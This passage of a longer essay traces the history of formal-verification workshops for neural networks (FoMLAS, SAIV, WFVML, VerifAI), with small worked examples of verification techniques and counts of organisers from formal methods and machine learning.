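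Three of the seven chairs came from the older meetings: Guy Katz and Nina Narodytska had run FoMLAS, and Taylor Johnson had organised VNN. The other four, Guy Avni, Giacobbe, Lukina and Christian Schilling, probably came from WOLVERINE, and they have chaired SAIV in pairs since then. The 37-member programme committee still included Chih-Hong Cheng, who had co-chaired the first FoMLAS in 2018.

### First or seventh?

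The organisers and the publisher number the editions differently. The organisers count Montreal as the seventh, which makes sense if they include the six FoMLAS editions from 2018 to 2023 but not WOLVERINE. Springer printed "First International Symposium" on the 2024 proceedings, *AI Verification* (edited by Avni, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2024), and has counted up from there.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
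|---|---|---|---|
| Place and dates | Montreal, 22–23 July | Zagreb, 21–22 July | Lisbon, 24–25 July |
| Host | CAV | CAV | FLoC, including CAV |
| Organisers' number | 7th | 8th | 9th |
| Springer's number | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Number in the VNN-COMP report | 7th | 8th | 3rd |
| Papers in the proceedings | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Competition papers in the proceedings | none | 4 | 4 |

The 2025 proceedings use both counts. The title page has "Second International Symposium", but Giacobbe and Lukina (2026), in *Preface*, introduce the book as the proceedings of the eighth. The organisers of VNN-COMP, which SAIV hosts, have also used both. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, wrote "7th" and Kaulen and colleagues wrote "8th" a year later, but Ladner and colleagues switched to "third" in 2026. The computer science bibliography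 dblp lists the first volume under *1st AI Verification 2014*, a date ten years too early.

"Seventh symposium" makes the series sound more established than it was, since the earlier six were workshops and most published nothing formal. But it describes the community more accurately than "first" would. SAIV kept FoMLAS's usual host, the competition, and the three kinds of submission from FoMLAS 2019, including presentation-only papers. Katz also posted the 2024 call to the old VNN mailing list, with a link to "previous editions".

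### How the meeting grew

The 2025 edition has the fullest record. Giacobbe and Lukina received 28 submissions, not counting papers from the competition. Three committee members reviewed each one, knowing who had written it, and the committee accepted 13 (46%), including eight regular papers, four extended abstracts and one case study. Benchmark and case-study papers were a new category that year, for practical evaluations and lessons from deploying safety-critical systems.

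Six invited speakers came to Zagreb, including Nora Ammann of the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British research funder, and Masaki Waga of Kyoto University. Round-table discussions followed their talks. The symposium also had more than 20 posters, some on published results and some on unfinished work.

For 2026, the publisher's description of *AI Verification* (Avni and Schilling, 2026) lists 17 full papers and four competition papers, selected from 34 submissions. The acceptance rate was 50% if the 34 exclude competition papers, as the 2025 figure did, or 62% (21 of 34) if they include them. Either way, the symposium had grown but remained small.

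Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT was the keynote speaker in Lisbon, and the chairs invited four other speakers. One of them, Lenka Tětková of the Technical University of Denmark, announced a talk on interpreting, probing and steering latent spaces, the internal representations a network computes between its input and output. Researchers probe a latent space by training a simple model to predict some feature from it, and steer a network by changing the representation directly. Neither technique requires a proof, so the talk departed somewhat from FoMLAS's original subject.

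### What people published

The first two volumes contain 22 papers, not counting the competition papers. The table below groups them by topic based on their titles, as listed in dblp for 2024 and in the contents of *AI Verification* (Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) for 2025. Each paper counts once, and a paper on a controller or an autonomous vehicle goes under control even if it also presents a verification method.

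| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying networks or measuring their robustness or error | 3 | 8 |
| Control and autonomous systems | 1 | 2 |
| Training or repairing networks | 1 | 1 |
| Languages and logics for specification | 0 | 1 |
| Explaining networks | 2 | 0 |
| Using learning to write or verify programs | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 13 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the paper on concept-based analysis counts as explanation but could arguably count as specification. Still, no reasonable change would put more than one paper, CTRAIN (2025), under certified training. The other paper in its row, from 2024, repairs vision transformers, a kind of image network, after training.

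Language models appear mostly as tools. They are mentioned in one title each year, for analysing another network in 2024 and for proposing class invariants, which are conditions that every object of a given type in a program must always satisfy, in 2025. The closest work to a result about language models themselves is an extended abstract on how hard it is to reason formally about state space models, an architecture that some language models use instead of the transformer.

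The calls may help explain why training is so rare. They list verification, testing, specification, explanation and program synthesis, but none of the three years' calls lists training networks that are easier to verify.

### Learning and proof in the same method

The first paper in the 2024 volume, Ziyan Luo and Xujie Si's *Chronosymbolic Learning*, is about solving constrained Horn clauses, logical rules that can describe what must remain true while a program runs. It uses both induction from data and deduction from rules, the two styles of reasoning that the Dagstuhl organisers had contrasted.

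A small program shows how the two styles can work together. It starts with x = 0 and adds 2 as long as x is below 10, and the task is to prove that x never equals 7. The proof needs an invariant, a condition I(x) that satisfies three rules:

- I(0) holds.
- If I(x) holds and x < 10, then I(x + 2) holds.
- I(7) does not hold.

A learner that has seen the states 0, 2, 4 and 6 might guess that x ≤ 6. A logical solver rejects this guess under the second rule because 6 satisfies the guess but 8 does not. The learner adds 8 to its data and might now guess that x is even. This guess satisfies all three rules, so the claim holds on every run. The solver's check is exact, so it does not matter how the learner arrived at the guess.

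In certified training, the subject of CTRAIN, the verifier instead becomes part of the learning, as in Wong and Kolter's work. The choice of bound affects what the network learns. Suppose the small network from the first section has two adjustable weights, a and b, neither of them negative:

y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

The training targets are y = 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, and the property is again y ≤ 1.5. Setting a = b = 1 fits the data perfectly and satisfies the property, but interval bounds only show that y ≤ a + b = 2. If training requires an interval proof, a + b must be at most 1.5, and the closest fit is then a = b = 0.75. The network now outputs 0.75 instead of 1 at both points, and this loss of accuracy is due only to the loose bound.

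Linear bounds avoid the loss here. They give

y ≤ a(x + 1)/2 + b(1 − x)/2,

and the largest value of the right-hand side is the larger of a and b. The weights can therefore stay at 1. Tighter bounds usually take longer to compute, though. Brix and colleagues describe one way to reduce the cost. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich that can also train robust networks, passes zonotopes for many examples through the network at once on a graphics processor.

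Giacobbe and Lukina added "differentiable proof certificates" to the topics in 2025. These offer another way to combine learning with proof. A certificate for a control system can be a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like the energy of a system running down. According to talk slides by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, V must be positive away from the target and must fall as the system moves. If the state x changes at the rate −x, the original small network with a = b = 1 is such a function, since it computes the absolute value of x. When x is positive, V = x and changes at the rate −x. When x is negative, V = −x and changes at the rate x. Both rates are negative, so the system approaches 0. A learner can search for V by any method, as long as a verifier then checks the two conditions.

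Manino studies controllers that work with rounded numbers, where the second condition can fail. If the controller rounds x to the nearest whole number before acting, it does nothing once x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and V stops falling. His version of the certificate therefore leaves out a region around the target.

### Rounded and encrypted networks

*Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, a 2024 paper by Pei Huang and colleagues, also deals with the effects of rounding. Engineers quantise a network, storing its numbers with fewer bits, so that it will run on cheaper hardware, and then need to know how much its outputs have changed. Two networks f and g with one output each are δ-equivalent on a set of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the set.

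Suppose f(x) = ReLU(0.9x) + ReLU(−0.9x), and quantisation rounds 0.9 up to 1, which turns f into the original small network g. For x between −1 and 1, f lies between 0 and 0.9 and g lies between 0 and 1. Verifying the networks separately gives only these ranges, which allow a difference of up to 1 because they ignore that both networks receive the same input. If the verifier gives both the same x and splits on its sign, the difference g(x) − f(x) is 0.1x when x ≥ 0 and −0.1x when x ≤ 0. This is at most 0.1, so the networks are δ-equivalent for δ = 0.1.

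The two cases are independent, so two processors can work on them at the same time. Two of Huang's co-authors, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, also develop Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou already divides queries among processors with an algorithm called Split-and-Conquer.

Homomorphic encryption raises a similar problem. It lets a server run a network on data it cannot read, but many schemes can only add and multiply. The server therefore has to replace each ReLU with a polynomial and needs a guarantee that the replacement does little harm. Manino and his collaborators presented work on this problem at FoMLAS in 2023 and again at SAIV in 2025, one sign that researchers stayed with the series through the change of name.

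For inputs between −1 and 1, the polynomial p(z) = (z² + z + 1/8)/2 differs from ReLU(z) by at most 1/16. On the small network, the two errors add up to at most 1/8. The true output is never above 1, so the encrypted version never exceeds 1.125 and still satisfies y ≤ 1.5. A deep network is harder to analyse because errors in each layer carry into the next. They can also push a value outside the range from −1 to 1, where p soon becomes a poor approximation of ReLU.

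### Two papers about tools

The 2025 volume was the first to include papers by competitors in VNN-COMP. One of these four papers describes NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that finished fifth of eight in the 2024 competition. NNV computes the set of outputs a network can reach and represents this set with stars. A star is a centre plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, where the weights must satisfy linear constraints.

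On the small network, with x between −1 and 1, the first star has one weight, t, which equals x. The ReLUs split it into two stars, one with t ≥ 0 and y = t, and the other with t ≤ 0 and y = −t. Across both stars, y takes exactly the values from 0 to 1, which proves that y ≤ 1.5.

Stars also preserve which inputs lead to which outputs. If the property were y ≤ 0.8, the same two stars would show that it fails exactly when x is above 0.8 or below −0.8. Many verifiers stop at the first counterexample, but NNV can return all of them. However, the number of stars can double at each ReLU, so the team uses the exact method last. In the 2024 competition, NNV first ran the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it found none, it tried a coarse approximation of the reachable set, then a finer one, and computed the exact set only if both failed and the network allowed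 it.

A verifier also relies on the deployed software to compute each operation as the verifier assumes. A 2026 paper from the SONNX working group, involving the Portuguese company Critical Software, deals with this assumption. SONNX, whose members include Airbus and Thales, is trying to define a safe version of the ONNX file format for industries such as aerospace. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, the paper specifies each operation at a mathematical level and an implementation level, and proves that the implementation level correctly carries out the mathematical one.

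At the mathematical level, entry i of ReLU's output would equal max(0, xᵢ). The implementation would be a loop over an array in memory. An invariant, as in the kind of problem Luo and Si study, can connect the two. Here the invariant is that after k steps the first k entries of the output are correct, so the whole output is correct when the loop ends. The group can then extract code, for instance in C, and engineers can test faster implementations against it.

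Other operations leave more room for disagreement. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Ladner and colleagues had to allow for such effects at VNN-COMP 2026, because a verifier and the reference ONNX software may compute slightly different outputs for the same input.

### The cost of a formal publication

The SAIV proceedings appear in Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science, so authors get a formal, citable publication. This is a clear gain for formal methods researchers. FoMLAS had offered such a publication only in 2022. In the first two years, even unfinished work could qualify for the SAIV proceedings. One extended abstract from 2025, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2026), is 18 pages long, the most that the chairs recommended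 for a full paper.

Machine learning researchers may see formal publication at SAIV as a drawback, because the large conferences normally refuse work that has already been formally published. An author who publishes a result at SAIV gives up the chance to send it to NeurIPS or ICML. The chairs have always accepted presentation-only papers, which avoid this problem. In DMANET's *2nd CfP* (2026), Avni and Schilling explained that papers from the two fields are scattered over many conferences and that attending SAIV should give "a wide picture of the latest research". But the author of a presentation-only paper gets only a talk, and the audience may not include the people who review or hire in machine learning.

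Avni and Schilling also made two changes in 2026 that did little for such authors. They dropped extended abstracts but kept short papers, and they added a track for papers based on a submission to one of four conferences at FLoC: CAV, IJCAR, SAT and KR. The first three specialise in verification and automated reasoning, and KR covers the part of AI that represents knowledge in logic. Authors using this track had until 1 May to submit, five weeks later than everyone else. Decisions were due two weeks after that, so the chairs may have planned to use reviews from the other conference. They created no similar track for papers submitted to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

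The idea that formal proceedings keep machine learning researchers away is an inference, since none of the chairs' calls or prefaces mentions losing authors over the publication rules. The contents of the proceedings support it only weakly. They include just one paper on certified training, but FoMLAS left training off its list of topics even when its proceedings were informal. The developers of α,β-CROWN, which grew out of machine learning research and won VNN-COMP in both 2024 and 2026, contributed none of the four competition papers in 2025. They may have seen no need to describe the tool again after a long series of papers on it.

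## Verification workshops at machine learning conferences

FoMLAS and SAIV invited machine learning researchers to a formal methods conference. In 2022, nine organisers brought formal verification to a machine learning conference, ICML, with the Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning (WFVML). They included Huan Zhang, first author of CROWN, and Clark Barrett, a co-author of Reluplex. Their stated aims were to make machine learning researchers aware of formal verification and to bring together people from related fields, such as programming languages, robotics, computer security and optimisation (ICML, 2022). FoMLAS had not needed the first aim, because most people who attend CAV already consider verification important.

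The workshop also competed for its audience with at least 14 other ICML workshops held the same day. These included one on adversarial machine learning and one on safe learning for self-driving cars, either of which could easily have attracted researchers interested in robust networks.

### The first programme

The ICML workshop scheduled six half-hour invited talks, six 15-minute contributed talks, two poster sessions and a 45-minute panel. It had 23 papers, including the six presented as contributed talks. Judging by their titles, 19 are about proving a property of a trained model or building models that are easier to verify. The other four are about poisoned training data, privacy, detecting adversarial inputs, and control policies written as programs.

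At least three of the 19 deal with training or designing networks for verification, a subject rare at SAIV and absent from its calls for papers.

Two of the invited talks were about reducing the work of verification. Gagandeep Singh, the first author of DeepPoly, spoke on sharing proofs between problems. For example, suppose a verifier has already shown that the small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), gives y ≤ 2 whenever both ReLUs return values between 0 and 1. If the inputs now range from −0.5 to 0.8, the ReLUs return at most 0.8 and 0.5. These values fall within the earlier ranges, so the old proof applies and the verifier can stop there. In a deep network, it may skip most of the calculation this way.

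M. Pawan Kumar, a co-author of Bunel's unified view, spoke on using neural networks to verify neural networks. For example, a trained network can choose which ReLU a branch-and-bound search splits next. A bad choice makes the search longer but cannot make the proof wrong, because the verifier still computes every bound itself.

### Three papers from 2022

Patrick Henriksen, Francesco Leofante and Alessio Lomuscio came from the verification side, and the last two had taken part in the VNN symposium in 2019. Their paper, *Verification-friendly Networks*, makes a case for the parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope a instead of turning them into zero. Training chooses the slope. For a between 0 and 1, the function is

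PReLU(z) = az + (1 − a)ReLU(z).

A verifier can treat the first term exactly because it is linear. Only the second term needs the triangle relaxation, and the factor 1 − a shrinks the triangle. For z between −1 and 1, the triangle's area is 1/2 with an ordinary ReLU and 1/4 when a = 1/2.

Parametric ReLUs do not always bring this gain, though. With them, the small network computes (1 − a)|x|. To get |x| back, training would have to divide the output weights by 1 − a, which restores the triangle to its old size. Interval bounds get worse. With a = 1/2 and output weights of 2, each term lies between −1 and 2, so the interval upper bound on y rises from 2 to 4. Parametric ReLUs therefore help when a network needs less nonlinearity than ordinary ReLUs impose.

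Alessandro De Palma, Rudy Bunel and colleagues combined training and verification differently in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*. IBP (interval bound propagation) is the interval method from the first section. When training required an interval proof of y ≤ 1.5, the small network's weights had to fall from 1 to 0.75. A regulariser is less strict because it adds a penalty to the training objective instead of imposing a requirement.

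Suppose both weights equal w. The true maximum of y is then w and the interval bound is 2w, so the bound is too high by w. Training could minimise

2(1 − w)² + λw,

where the first term measures the error on the two training points and λ sets the size of the penalty. The minimum is at w = 1 − λ/4, which is 0.95 for λ = 0.2. Intervals alone cannot prove y ≤ 1.5 for this network, since they give 1.9, but branch and bound can after one split. It could have done so at w = 1 too. In larger networks, however, a small loss of accuracy can buy tighter bounds and so save many splits.

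The third paper, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, returned to the collision-avoidance system from the Reluplex tests. Katz and colleagues had proved properties of single decisions, which do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter. Stanley Bak, a VNN-COMP organiser, and Dung Tran analysed the closed loop and found that the neural network compression of an early prototype was unsafe.

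They used backreachability, which starts from the collisions and finds the earlier states that lead to them. For example, suppose the small network controls a system whose state x becomes x + y/2 at each step, and any state of 1.2 or more is a collision. Since y = |x|, a collision follows in one step exactly when x ≥ 0.8. The verifier then looks for states that lead to 0.8 or more, and continues backward in the same way.

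Bak and Tran also quantised, or rounded, the state. If the system rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before passing it to the network, the network receives only a few inputs, and the verifier can run it on each one. But rounding changes the answer. A state of 0.78 rounds to 1, so y = 1 and the next state is 1.28, a collision. Without rounding, the next state is 1.17, which is safe. A counterexample found with rounding therefore needs to be checked on the original system.

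Rounding can also hide a collision. A state of 0.1 rounds to 0, so y = 0 and the state never changes. In the original system, the state grows by half at every step and passes 1.2 on the seventh. A safety proof for the rounded system applies to the deployed system only if that system rounds in the same way or the verifier accounts for the difference.

### The second edition

*2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning* (ICML 2023) lists eight invited speakers, ten organisers, a panel and remote participation through Zoom. The organisers repeated their two aims and called the first workshop a success.

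Two of the invited talks extended guarantees beyond a single fixed network. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kwiatkowska (2023) discussed networks that have a probability distribution over their weights. Suppose the small network's two weights vary independently, each equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 2. The property y ≤ 1.5 holds for all x between −1 and 1 only if neither weight exceeds 1.5, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9. The average output is 1.25|x|, which never exceeds 1.25, so the averaged prediction satisfies the property even though more than half of the individual networks violate it. The verification method therefore has to depend on whether the user cares about the averaged prediction or the individual networks.

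*Certifying Robustness* (Albarghouthi and Zhang, 2023) covered attacks on the training data as well as on the finished network. Albarghouthi had earlier chaired FoMLAS. One technique in this area is to split the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. Each poisoned example an attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the vote is 70 to 30, the attacker can add up to 19 poisoned examples without changing the result. This guarantee covers every training set the attacker could produce within that limit, not just the inputs to a finished network.

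The organisers gave an outstanding paper prize to *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, in which Banerjee, Singh and Singh asked what a proof of robustness depends on. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds its rival's by h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the values of two hidden neurons. If the verifier shows that h₁ is at least 2 and h₂ is at most 1, the difference is at least 1 and the label cannot change. The proof depends most on the bound on h₁. If h₁ responds to the sky behind an aeroplane and not to the aeroplane, the proof is still valid, but the network is robust for a bad reason.

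Banerjee and colleagues found that the proofs for ordinary networks relied more on spurious input features than the proofs for networks trained to be provably robust. Provably robust training filtered out spurious features but sometimes removed meaningful ones too. Combining adversarial and provably robust training balanced filtering out spurious features with keeping meaningful ones.

A poster from ETH Zurich, *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, dealt with the same two kinds of training. Adversarial training uses the worst input an attack can find, so it can underestimate the worst case, while certified training uses a bound that can overestimate it. On the small network with equal weights w, an attack finds y = w and intervals give 2w. A method that trains on the halfway value, 1.5w, can keep w at 1 and still meet the limit of 1.5. The halfway value is not a proven bound, so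 a verifier has to check the network after training.

ICML's *Afternoon Poster Session* lists 11 papers, including this one and the prize winner. By the test used for 2022, only four of the 11 are about proving properties of networks. Others present attacks, estimate robustness without proving it, give statistical error bounds or examine what language models capture about a program's meaning. But the list covers only the afternoon, so it is weak evidence that the workshop had broadened.

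These lists also contain mistakes. The afternoon list names John Doe, of "Dark Matter", as a co-author of one paper, presumably a leftover placeholder. The 2022 programme lists a paper on benchmarks from computer systems twice, with five authors in one entry and two in the other. Such mistakes matter little for identifying the papers' subjects but more for counting the people involved.

ICML's pages don't list an archival status for either edition, but the papers were probably non-archival, as workshop papers at machine learning conferences usually are. That would have let authors present work at WFVML and still publish it at a conference. One 2023 paper, on verifying networks with general nonlinearities, later appeared at TACAS.

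### A third edition, and the gap at NeurIPS

WFVML's organisers next announced a full-day workshop at NeurIPS in Vancouver for 14 or 15 December, with papers due in August, but marked it as a proposal (WFVML, 2024). NeurIPS requires workshop organisers to submit proposals (NeurIPS, 2024), so the announcement does not mean that the conference had agreed. The workshop probably did not take place, since its site never confirmed the date or the tentative schedule.

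The proposal had a slightly different name, the Workshop on Formal Verification *and* Machine Learning. Its topics included using machine learning to verify ordinary software, as well as formal verification for generative AI. The organisers argued that people who verify learning systems and people who use learning to verify software both work across the two fields, but have had little contact because they write for different audiences and attend different conferences. SAIV had adopted a scope covering both kinds of work that summer.

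NeurIPS has apparently never hosted a workshop devoted to verifying neural networks. The closest was probably *Machine Learning with Guarantees*, in December 2019. Its examples include Wong and Kolter's work, but most of the others are statistical, such as bounds on how often a model will be wrong on new data.

A statistical bound answers a different question from a verifier. If a classifier gets 2% of 10,000 test images wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence, a true error rate of at most

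0.02 + √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.032,

provided that the i.i.d. assumption discussed at Dagstuhl holds. This tells the user how often to expect mistakes but not where they are. A verifier does not need the assumption, but covers only the set of inputs it was given.

According to NeurIPS (2019), workshop reviewers judged submissions on relevance and significance and did not have to provide detailed feedback. There were no formal proceedings, and authors could submit the same work elsewhere at the same time. Acceptance at such a workshop is therefore poor evidence that anyone had checked a paper's proofs.

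The other closely related workshop that year was *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making*, organised by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues and held on 13 December. The nine talk abstracts published by NeurIPS (2019) are mostly about reinforcement learning and optimisation under uncertainty, and none is about proving properties of a given neural network. One, from Stanford, describes a driving system that uses backward reachability to stay safe when other cars behave unexpectedly.

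The share of posters on verification is unknown for both workshops. For the decision-making workshop, NeurIPS lists the presenters but not their titles. The presenters include Tsui-Wei Weng, a co-author of CROWN, and Nathan Fulton, whose joint work on safe reinforcement learning featured at FLoC in 2018, so some of the posters may have been about verification. For the other workshop, NeurIPS's *Coffee Break / Poster Session 2* (2019) lists no titles and contains only a link to the organisers' site.

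A better record exists for SafeML, a workshop at ICLR in the same year. In an account published by the Future of Life Institute, one of the workshop's organisers lists four topics under robustness, including verification and safe exploration. SafeML's list of accepted papers has 35 titles, and about three concern proofs about networks. One is Salman and colleagues' paper on the limits of convex relaxations. Another, by Chelsea Sidrane and Mykel Kochenderfer, is on verifying systems with neural network controllers, and the third is about making groups of networks provably more robust.

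Later workshops on related topics were no closer to neural network verification. The NeurIPS workshop *Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems* (2021) had three spotlight talks, on learning policies from stored data, planning boat trajectories and training agents against adversaries. *Related Workshops* (2022), compiled for TSRML, a workshop on trustworthy machine learning, listed WFVML alongside workshops that were mostly on attacks and security.

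### Two meanings of "verification"

When a workshop with "verification" in its name became established at a machine learning conference, it used the word differently. VerifAI, short for "AI Verification in the Wild", met in Singapore on 27 April 2025 as part of ICLR. In *VerifAI*, Lee, Zhao and colleagues describe theorem provers, satisfiability solvers and execution monitoring as reliable but hard to scale. Language models scale well but generate answers by probability, with no built-in guarantee that they are correct. The workshop was about combining the two, for example by using a formal tool to check a program or mathematical proof written by a model.

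Suppose someone asks a language model for a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number x. The specification requires the result to be non-negative and equal to either x or −x. If the model's first program always returns x, a solver finds the counterexample x = −1. Given this counterexample, the model writes a second version that returns −x when x is negative. The solver proves that this version meets the specification for every whole number.

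However, it would not prove this for 32-bit integers, which run from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. The smallest has no positive counterpart, so negating it overflows. A few ordinary tests would probably have missed that case.

The small network also computes an absolute value, but the proof there was about the network's own weights. This proof is about a program the model wrote, and it would be just as valid if a person had written the same lines. The method therefore works with a model of any size, even one whose weights are secret. But the proof covers only this program, and the model's next one may be wrong.

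The method also depends on the specification. A specification that required only a non-negative result would accept a program that always returned 0. When a model writes both the specification and the program, someone still has to check that the specification expresses what the user wanted. Network verification has a similar weakness, since robustness around one image does not guarantee that the image's label is correct.

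Some organisers have had to warn authors that using deep learning for verification is different from verifying neural networks. The organisers of DAV (2024), a workshop on deep learning for computer-aided verification, told authors that its subject was "how to use deep learning in verification, not to verify neural networks".

### From one meaning to the other

Paper lists can show whether machine learning workshops have moved from the first meaning to the second, but only for years whose titles survive. The table counts papers by title.

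| Workshop | Papers listed | Proving properties of models | Checking what a model generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeML, ICLR 2019 | 35 | 3 | 0 |
| WFVML, ICML 2022 | 23 | 19 | 0 |
| WFVML, ICML 2023, afternoon posters only | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Of these papers, one from 2023 on generating molecules that satisfy given constraints comes closest to the second meaning. VerifAI's subject falls almost entirely under that meaning, but ICLR's schedule for the workshop's second edition lists four groups of contributing authors without their paper titles. The move is therefore visible in the workshops' descriptions but cannot be confirmed or measured from the paper lists.

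The move from WFVML to VerifAI looks more like a replacement than a change of mind among the same people. None of WFVML's nine organisers from 2022 organised either edition of VerifAI. VerifAI-2 mostly lists workshops on code, mathematics and computer systems as related venues, and its website uses a template from MATH-AI, a NeurIPS workshop on mathematical reasoning. VerifAI kept the conventions of a machine learning workshop. Under its 2025 call for papers, submissions were to be anonymous and up to eight pages long, or two for "tiny papers", and reviewers might not read the appendices. Under MATH-AI's 2024 call, recently published work was eligible and accepted papers were non-archival.

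Machine learning workshops still included proofs about neural networks, but no longer had a workshop dedicated to them. According to TU Wien's *International Conference on Machine Learning 2024* (2024), nine of its researchers and their collaborators presented *Distillation based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees* at ICML's Next Generation of AI Safety workshop in July 2024. Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, and a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee allows for a small chance of error.

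If a small network agrees with a large one on 1,000 random inputs, then with 95% confidence they disagree on at most 0.3% of all inputs from the same source. A verifier can then prove a property of the small network, which is easier, and the result carries over to the large one except where the two disagree. This is weaker than an ordinary proof of robustness, because an attacker could look for inputs on which they disagree.

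A few people were involved both before and after the change. *VerifAI-2* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists Debangshu Banerjee and Gagandeep Singh, who wrote WFVML's prize paper with a third author, among the contributors to the second edition on 26 April 2026. Armando Solar-Lezama joined its organisers three months before his keynote at SAIV in Lisbon. In 2022 he helped organise an ICML workshop on reasoning systems that met on the same day as WFVML.

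## Who organised, spoke and published on both sides

Solar-Lezama is one of the few people with a role in both kinds of meeting. Organisers rarely publish the attendance lists that would show how few. Schloss Dagstuhl listed 33 participants for its 2017 seminar. The only other attendance figure appears to be for WOLVERINE, one of SAIV's two predecessors, which met in Paris on 17 July 2023. Roughly 30 people took part in each of its two sessions, according to its *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). Each session had an invited talk, one on program synthesis and the other on trusted reinforcement learning, followed by round-table discussions that the speakers hosted.

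Machine learning workshops can be much larger than WFVML, which had 23 papers at ICML 2022 and has no published attendance figure. The organisers of DataPerf, a workshop on benchmarking data at the same conference, reported that its predecessor at NeurIPS had more than 160 submissions and close to 200 participants.

The names of organisers, invited speakers and authors can replace attendance lists, since they are public and each person's earlier work is easy to look up.

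### Counting organisers and speakers

The count below covers WFVML in 2022 and 2023 and SAIV from 2024 to 2026. It leaves out the last FoMLAS, in 2023, and the invited speakers at WFVML 2023 and SAIV 2024, because complete lists are not available.

Each person is classified under formal methods, machine learning or another field, according to where they had mainly published before the event. These classifications are judgements based on biographies and best-known papers. Counting each person's publications in dblp over the last five years would be more exact and would probably change a few classifications. Anyone who appears at two events is counted once at each.

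The rule classifies people by where they published rather than by subject, because otherwise nearly everyone at these meetings would count as a formal methods researcher. For WFVML 2022, ICML's *Workshops* (2022) lists nine organisers, seven of whom worked mainly in machine learning: Cho-Jui Hsieh, Zico Kolter, Wan-Yi Lin, Aditi Raghunathan, Leslie Rice, Kaidi Xu and Huan Zhang. Zhang's subject was formal verification, but he had published CROWN at NeurIPS and, according to his biography, was then a postdoctoral researcher under Kolter at Carnegie Mellon.

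Clark Barrett was the only organiser from formal methods. The ninth, Martin Vechev, came from programming languages.

None of the six invited speakers came from formal methods, and only M. Pawan Kumar came from machine learning. Gagandeep Singh worked in programming languages, Suman Jana and Anton Dahbura in computer security, Somayeh Sojoudi in control and optimisation, and Changliu Liu in robotics. This brings the edition's total to one person from formal methods, eight from machine learning and six from other fields.

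The names for the other events come from ICML's *Workshops* (2023), the list of SAIV's seven chairs in 2024, Giacobbe and Lukina's preface for 2025, and the programme DMANET announced in March 2026.

| Event | Formal methods | Machine learning | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| WFVML 2022, organisers and speakers | 1: Barrett | 8: Hsieh, Kolter, Kumar, Lin, Raghunathan, Rice, Xu, Zhang | 6: Dahbura, Jana, Liu, Singh, Sojoudi, Vechev |
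| WFVML 2023, organisers | 0 | 6: Hsieh, Kolter, Müller, Rice, Shi, Zhang | 4: Anderson, Sojoudi, Ugare, Vechev |
| SAIV 2024, chairs | 5: Avni, Giacobbe, Katz, Lukina, Schilling | 0 | 2: Johnson, Narodytska |
| SAIV 2025, chairs and speakers | 4: Giacobbe, Lukina, Perez, Waga | 1: Giunchiglia | 3: Ammann, Arnaboldi, Costea |
| SAIV 2026, chairs and speakers | 3: Avni, Schilling, Žikelić | 2: Magliacane, Tětková | 2: Lindemann, Solar-Lezama |
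| Total | 13 | 17 | 17 |

The people in the last column have a mix of backgrounds. Brendon Anderson, Taylor Johnson and Lars Lindemann work on control. Shubham Ugare, Andreea Costea and Solar-Lezama work on programming languages, Luca Arnaboldi on security and Nina Narodytska on constraint solving. Nora Ammann works for a research funder.

Each series drew few people from the opposite field. Only one of the 25 places at WFVML went to a formal methods researcher, Barrett, who filled one of the 19 organiser places but was not an organiser when the workshop returned in 2023. At SAIV, machine learning researchers filled three of the 22 places, all as invited speakers, and none of the 11 organiser places.

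Vechev and Đorđe Žikelić are the hardest to classify. Vechev's group had published much of its recent work at machine learning conferences, and Žikelić trained in formal methods but often publishes at AI conferences. Counting both as machine learning researchers would raise SAIV's figure to four in 22 and leave the formal methods figure at WFVML unchanged.

### People with a role on both sides

The table contains 37 different people, 19 at WFVML and 18 at SAIV, and no one appears at both.

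Chance could explain part of the lack of overlap. If each series had picked its people at random from the same pool of N suitable researchers, the expected number picked by both would be 19 × 18/N. With a pool of 100 people, that is 3.4, and the chance of no overlap is about 1.5%. With a pool of 300, it is 1.1, and the chance of no overlap is about 30%. The true size of the pool is unknown, so the lack of overlap is suggestive but not conclusive. The two series also ran in different years, and some people may have changed subject in between.

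Including the known speakers from WFVML 2023 gives one match, Solar-Lezama. *Neurosymbolic Learning as a Path to Learning with Guarantees* (Solar-Lezama, 2023) argued that combining program structure with neural components can give learned systems stronger safety guarantees, a topic that also fits SAIV.

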